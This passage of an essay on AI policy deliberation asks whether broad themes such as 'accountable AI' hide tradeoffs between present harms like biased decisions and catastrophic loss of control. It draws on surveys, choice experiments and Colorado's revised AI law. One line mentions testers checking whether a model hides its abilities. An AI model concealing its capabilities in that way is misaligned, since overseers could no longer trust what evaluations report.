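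Delayed benefits might be harder to accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific advances. Suppose 100,000 people would die because a one-year delay made new treatments arrive later, and that the catastrophe the delay might prevent would kill 800 million. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the reduction would be 0.1 points should support the delay and someone who thinks it would be 0.001 points should not, but nobody can measure the true figure.

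*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a well-meaning planner would give up 70% or more of each year's consumption to reduce an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. The figure comes from a model of what people ought to give up under certain assumptions, not from a survey. No actual policy would eliminate the risk, and a government that slowed AI development would get only a small and uncertain reduction.

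Slowing AI development would delay some of its benefits. Governments could slow only the largest training projects and let hospitals keep using today's models, but patients would still wait for any cure that needed a more capable model. Slowing development creates less conflict between addressing present-day harms and reducing catastrophic risk, because slower change would also help workers, though it wouldn't help the victims of biased software.

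### Measures that serve both aims

Defenders of shared themes can fairly reply that some measures help with both kinds of risk, so nobody needs to choose. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a questionnaire from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented respondents with a proposal to test new AI programs for unintended bias and weak protection against hacking before anyone could use them for important decisions. The proposal covered several kinds of program, including those that utility companies use to allocate electricity during a shortage. Testing such a program could protect one district from unfair power cuts and also make an attack on the whole grid less likely.

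The reply fails when the two aims need different work from the same people. A tester who spends a week looking for bias in hiring software can't spend that week checking whether a model hides its abilities. The reply is stronger the more a measure consists of general powers, such as the right to inspect, but much weaker once an inspector has to choose what to inspect.

### Colorado's agreement and its price

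Another reply is that people with different motives can still produce policy, as in an incompletely theorised agreement, where they agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. Colorado is a fuller test of this than the focus groups that backed a "kill switch", because the state tried twice to reach such an agreement.

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems. A task force then looked for improvements. Its members formed two coalitions, one of public interest groups and one of technology companies, and found little to agree on, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. Polis later brought together representatives of business, education and consumer rights. After five months, in March 2026, they agreed on a plan, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches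 consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* explains that the revised law focuses mainly on transparency rather than discrimination and covers fewer systems. The new version also drops the original's governance requirements and instead sets out who is liable under existing anti-discrimination law.

So the reply is right that people who had been at odds for two years did produce a policy. Part of the compromise was to drop some of companies' duties to prevent discrimination in advance. Perhaps consumer advocates thought a law that would actually take effect was worth that concession. At least they knew what they were giving up, because they were negotiating over a text. Panel members who endorse a theme haven't yet negotiated the tradeoffs, and someone else may later do it for them.

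This reply fails if people agree only because they have left the disputed part to others. It can also fail after a law has passed, because if the legislature halves the regulator's budget, supporters who wanted different things from the law will defend different parts of the regulator's work.

### Choices that nobody has to make

The third reply is that organisers can create a conflict by forcing people to choose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can tell which features attract support. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or technology firms, and was either national or international.

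People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. In about half of the pairs, both proposals presumably had the same aim, so those pairs can't show a preference between the two. In the other half, people would have chosen safety about 62% of the time and innovation about 38%.

The respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of 4, so they would have accepted either kind of rule. A headline saying the public "rejects innovation" would be false, even though the experiment was sound.

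The choice still gave the researchers information that the ratings did not. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. It was also weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, who are most likely to sit on expert committees.

Forced choices may even change what people value. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026), a registered experiment with a planned sample of 2,000, tests this. Participants rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in traffic management. Most then choose between AI traffic systems that offer more of one and less of another, while a control group reads a neutral description. Everyone then rates the three aims again. If choosing changes the ratings, a choice exercise partly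 creates the priorities it is supposed to measure. The experiment runs until the end of December 2026 and has no results yet.

In a 2024 survey of people in six countries, Gallego and Kuo (*Preferences over AI Regulation*) found that arguments about the costs of regulation reduced support for it more than other arguments did in most policy areas. An organiser who leaves out the costs will therefore find more support for regulation than one who includes them. Including them doesn't guarantee a more accurate result, because an organiser can also exaggerate a cost.

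The reply that these conflicts are invented fails where something is scarce, as when a parliament has limited time or a regulator has limited staff. It also fails where a rule needs a single number, such as the size at which a model needs a licence. Organisers can check for a real tradeoff by naming the person who will have to make the choice. If they can't name anyone, they should probably let participants choose both.

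### What choice experiments have priced so far

Choice experiments can show how much people value each feature of an option, as well as which option they prefer. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* explains the theory behind them, which is that people choose the option they value most. Researchers infer the value of each feature from many such choices.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies this method to ethical principles for AI systems, but researchers could apply it to risks. Suppose the choices fit this formula, with invented weights:

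value of a policy = 0.02 × (thousands of wrongful decisions prevented) + 0.4 × (percentage points off the chance of losing control)

A policy that prevents 30,000 wrongful decisions is worth 0.6, and a policy that lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth 0.4. In the standard version of the model, the share of people who choose the first is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%. Dividing the weights shows that, on average, these people value preventing 20,000 wrongful decisions as much as lowering the chance of losing control by one percentage point.

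No published experiment appears to have measured how people trade off loss of control against a present-day harm. The closest, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents chose between proposals for international agreements that differed in how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal and who would enforce it. Each agreement focused on user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risk in general.

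When asked separately to rank their concerns, respondents most often put autonomous weapons and job losses first. Yet when they chose between agreements, those that protected user data were the most popular. The three researchers are unsure why, but suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy. If so, this is another case where people wouldn't deal first with what worries them most. People may also have hesitated to limit their own country's weapons.

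Existential risk was on the list of concerns, but none of the agreements covered it specifically. Some respondents may have taken "AI risk in general" to include it, but nobody can tell which ones. So even this very large experiment can't show how much protection from job loss or misinformation people would give up for protection from a catastrophe. The agreements also differed by subject without specifying amounts, so the results show which subjects people preferred but not how much of one they would trade for another.

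It would be hard to measure how much people would give up to reduce a catastrophic risk. Most people find it difficult to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and their choices might barely change if one replaced the other. An experiment would have to check for this by showing different people different probabilities. If their answers were the same, they would not be a valid measure of the tradeoff.

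### Budgets and packages

Panels can face these choices without any statistical model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the remit of a democratic process as a prompt that defines the decision it has to make. It also distinguishes processes by how much power they have. At the lowest level, a panel informs an authority, which interprets its recommendations as it likes. One level up, the authority must carry out the panel's decision as written unless it uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it. "AI must be accountable" is acceptable at the lower level but wouldn't work at the higher one, because nobody could carry it out as written. Asking a panel for text that an official could apply immediately is an easy way to bring out disagreements.

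A fixed budget makes participants face tradeoffs more directly. But they need to know what the money would buy as well as how large each risk is. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk management standard ISO 31000, which advises putting effort into each risk in proportion to its expected harm. That can waste money if a large risk is very hard to reduce, like the attack on the power grid in the earlier example. Participants should also be free to leave points unspent, so that people who want less regulation don't have to pretend otherwise.

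If respondents don't have to work within a budget, even a careful survey can produce a long list of policies they like. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes tests of 79 economic policies, from taxes on AI to wage insurance, with arguments for and against. CSAIP ranks the policies by relative support and warns that the most popular may not be the best. A legislator could use the ranking to see which policies face resistance, but not which of two popular and expensive ones people would drop if the country could afford only one.

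Policy packages are a better choice when measures interfere with one another. An organiser could offer a panel these two:

- **Package A:** companies publish the weights of all but the most dangerous models, nobody monitors private use, and a large team of inspectors checks the software that employers and banks buy.
- **Package B:** companies keep their weights secret and monitor use under strict privacy rules, and most inspectors test the most capable models before release.

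Both packages could be called "accountable AI". Members would have to discuss what each gives up, and could write a third package if they disliked both. That option is important because otherwise the organisers decide which compromises are possible.

### Votes after both sides, and the people who lost

The University of Maryland survey, conducted in July and August 2025, shows how to ask about specific proposals. For most of them, the 1,202 respondents read arguments on both sides and rated how convincing each was before giving a verdict. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

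Between 77% and 84% of people found each argument for tests before release convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against them convincing. Many must have been convinced by arguments on both sides. For example, 84% accepted that companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors, and 64% accepted that the private sector can deal with risks faster than the government, so at least 48% must have accepted both. In the end, 79% favoured the tests, and this majority means more than agreement with a slogan because people reached it after taking the objections seriously.

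Support for the six proposals ranged only from 74% to 80%, so the survey can't show which respondents would put first. They judged each proposal separately and could approve all of them. It would have helped to ask, for example, which two Congress should pass if it had time for only two. The Program for Public Consultation also told respondents that some experts fear AI programs that people cannot control, but none of the proposals dealt with that danger. The closest was a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision.

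The survey is better at showing who disagreed. Among independents, 37% opposed the tests, compared with 16% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats. The opposing argument that most people found convincing was that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests. Lawmakers could address that concern, for instance by requiring the testers to publish their methods.

Mini-publics rarely provide as much. Besides the votes on each recommendation, a panel's report could include a few sentences written by the members who voted against it. A minority that objects to monitoring because of privacy needs a different answer from one that objects because monitoring doesn't go far enough, and a vote count alone would lump them together.

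### A test with two kinds of group

None of these designs shows whether the theme itself hid tradeoffs. To find out, organisers would have to randomly assign groups to either a shared theme or a list of separate risks, and give every group the same evidence. No one seems to have done this with AI.

The Stanford deliberation of October 2025 is a good model for most of the method. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's original AI law, before the state rewrote it. They covered AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use the software. They had definite proposals to accept or reject, with identifiable people on the other side of each. Because the law concerned algorithms that make decisions about people,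 the event doesn't show how people weigh such decisions against loss of control over AI.

On a question that divides people evenly, chance could produce a gap of about nine percentage points between the 202 national participants and their control group, and about 18 points between the much smaller Colorado groups. The national comparison could therefore detect a substantial change in opinion, but the Colorado comparison could detect only a very large one.

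A test of whether shared themes hide tradeoffs would keep the control group. Half of the small groups would discuss how to make AI companies accountable, and the other half would discuss biased decisions, job losses, misinformation and loss of control as separate items. Afterwards, all participants would privately divide the same regulator's budget and guess how the other members of their group had divided it.

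The guesses are the most informative part. If both halves are equally divided over the budget but people in the theme groups think they agree far more than they do, the theme has hidden their disagreement from them. If their guesses are as accurate as everyone else's, the theme was harmless, at least to the participants. If people in the theme groups really do end up closer together, perhaps because the theme helped them see what the risks have in common, the objection would be wrong and organisers would have a good reason to use themes more often.

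With 202 participants, the two halves would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a ten-point difference, they would need about 390 people in each half, and somewhat more in practice because members of the same small group influence one another.
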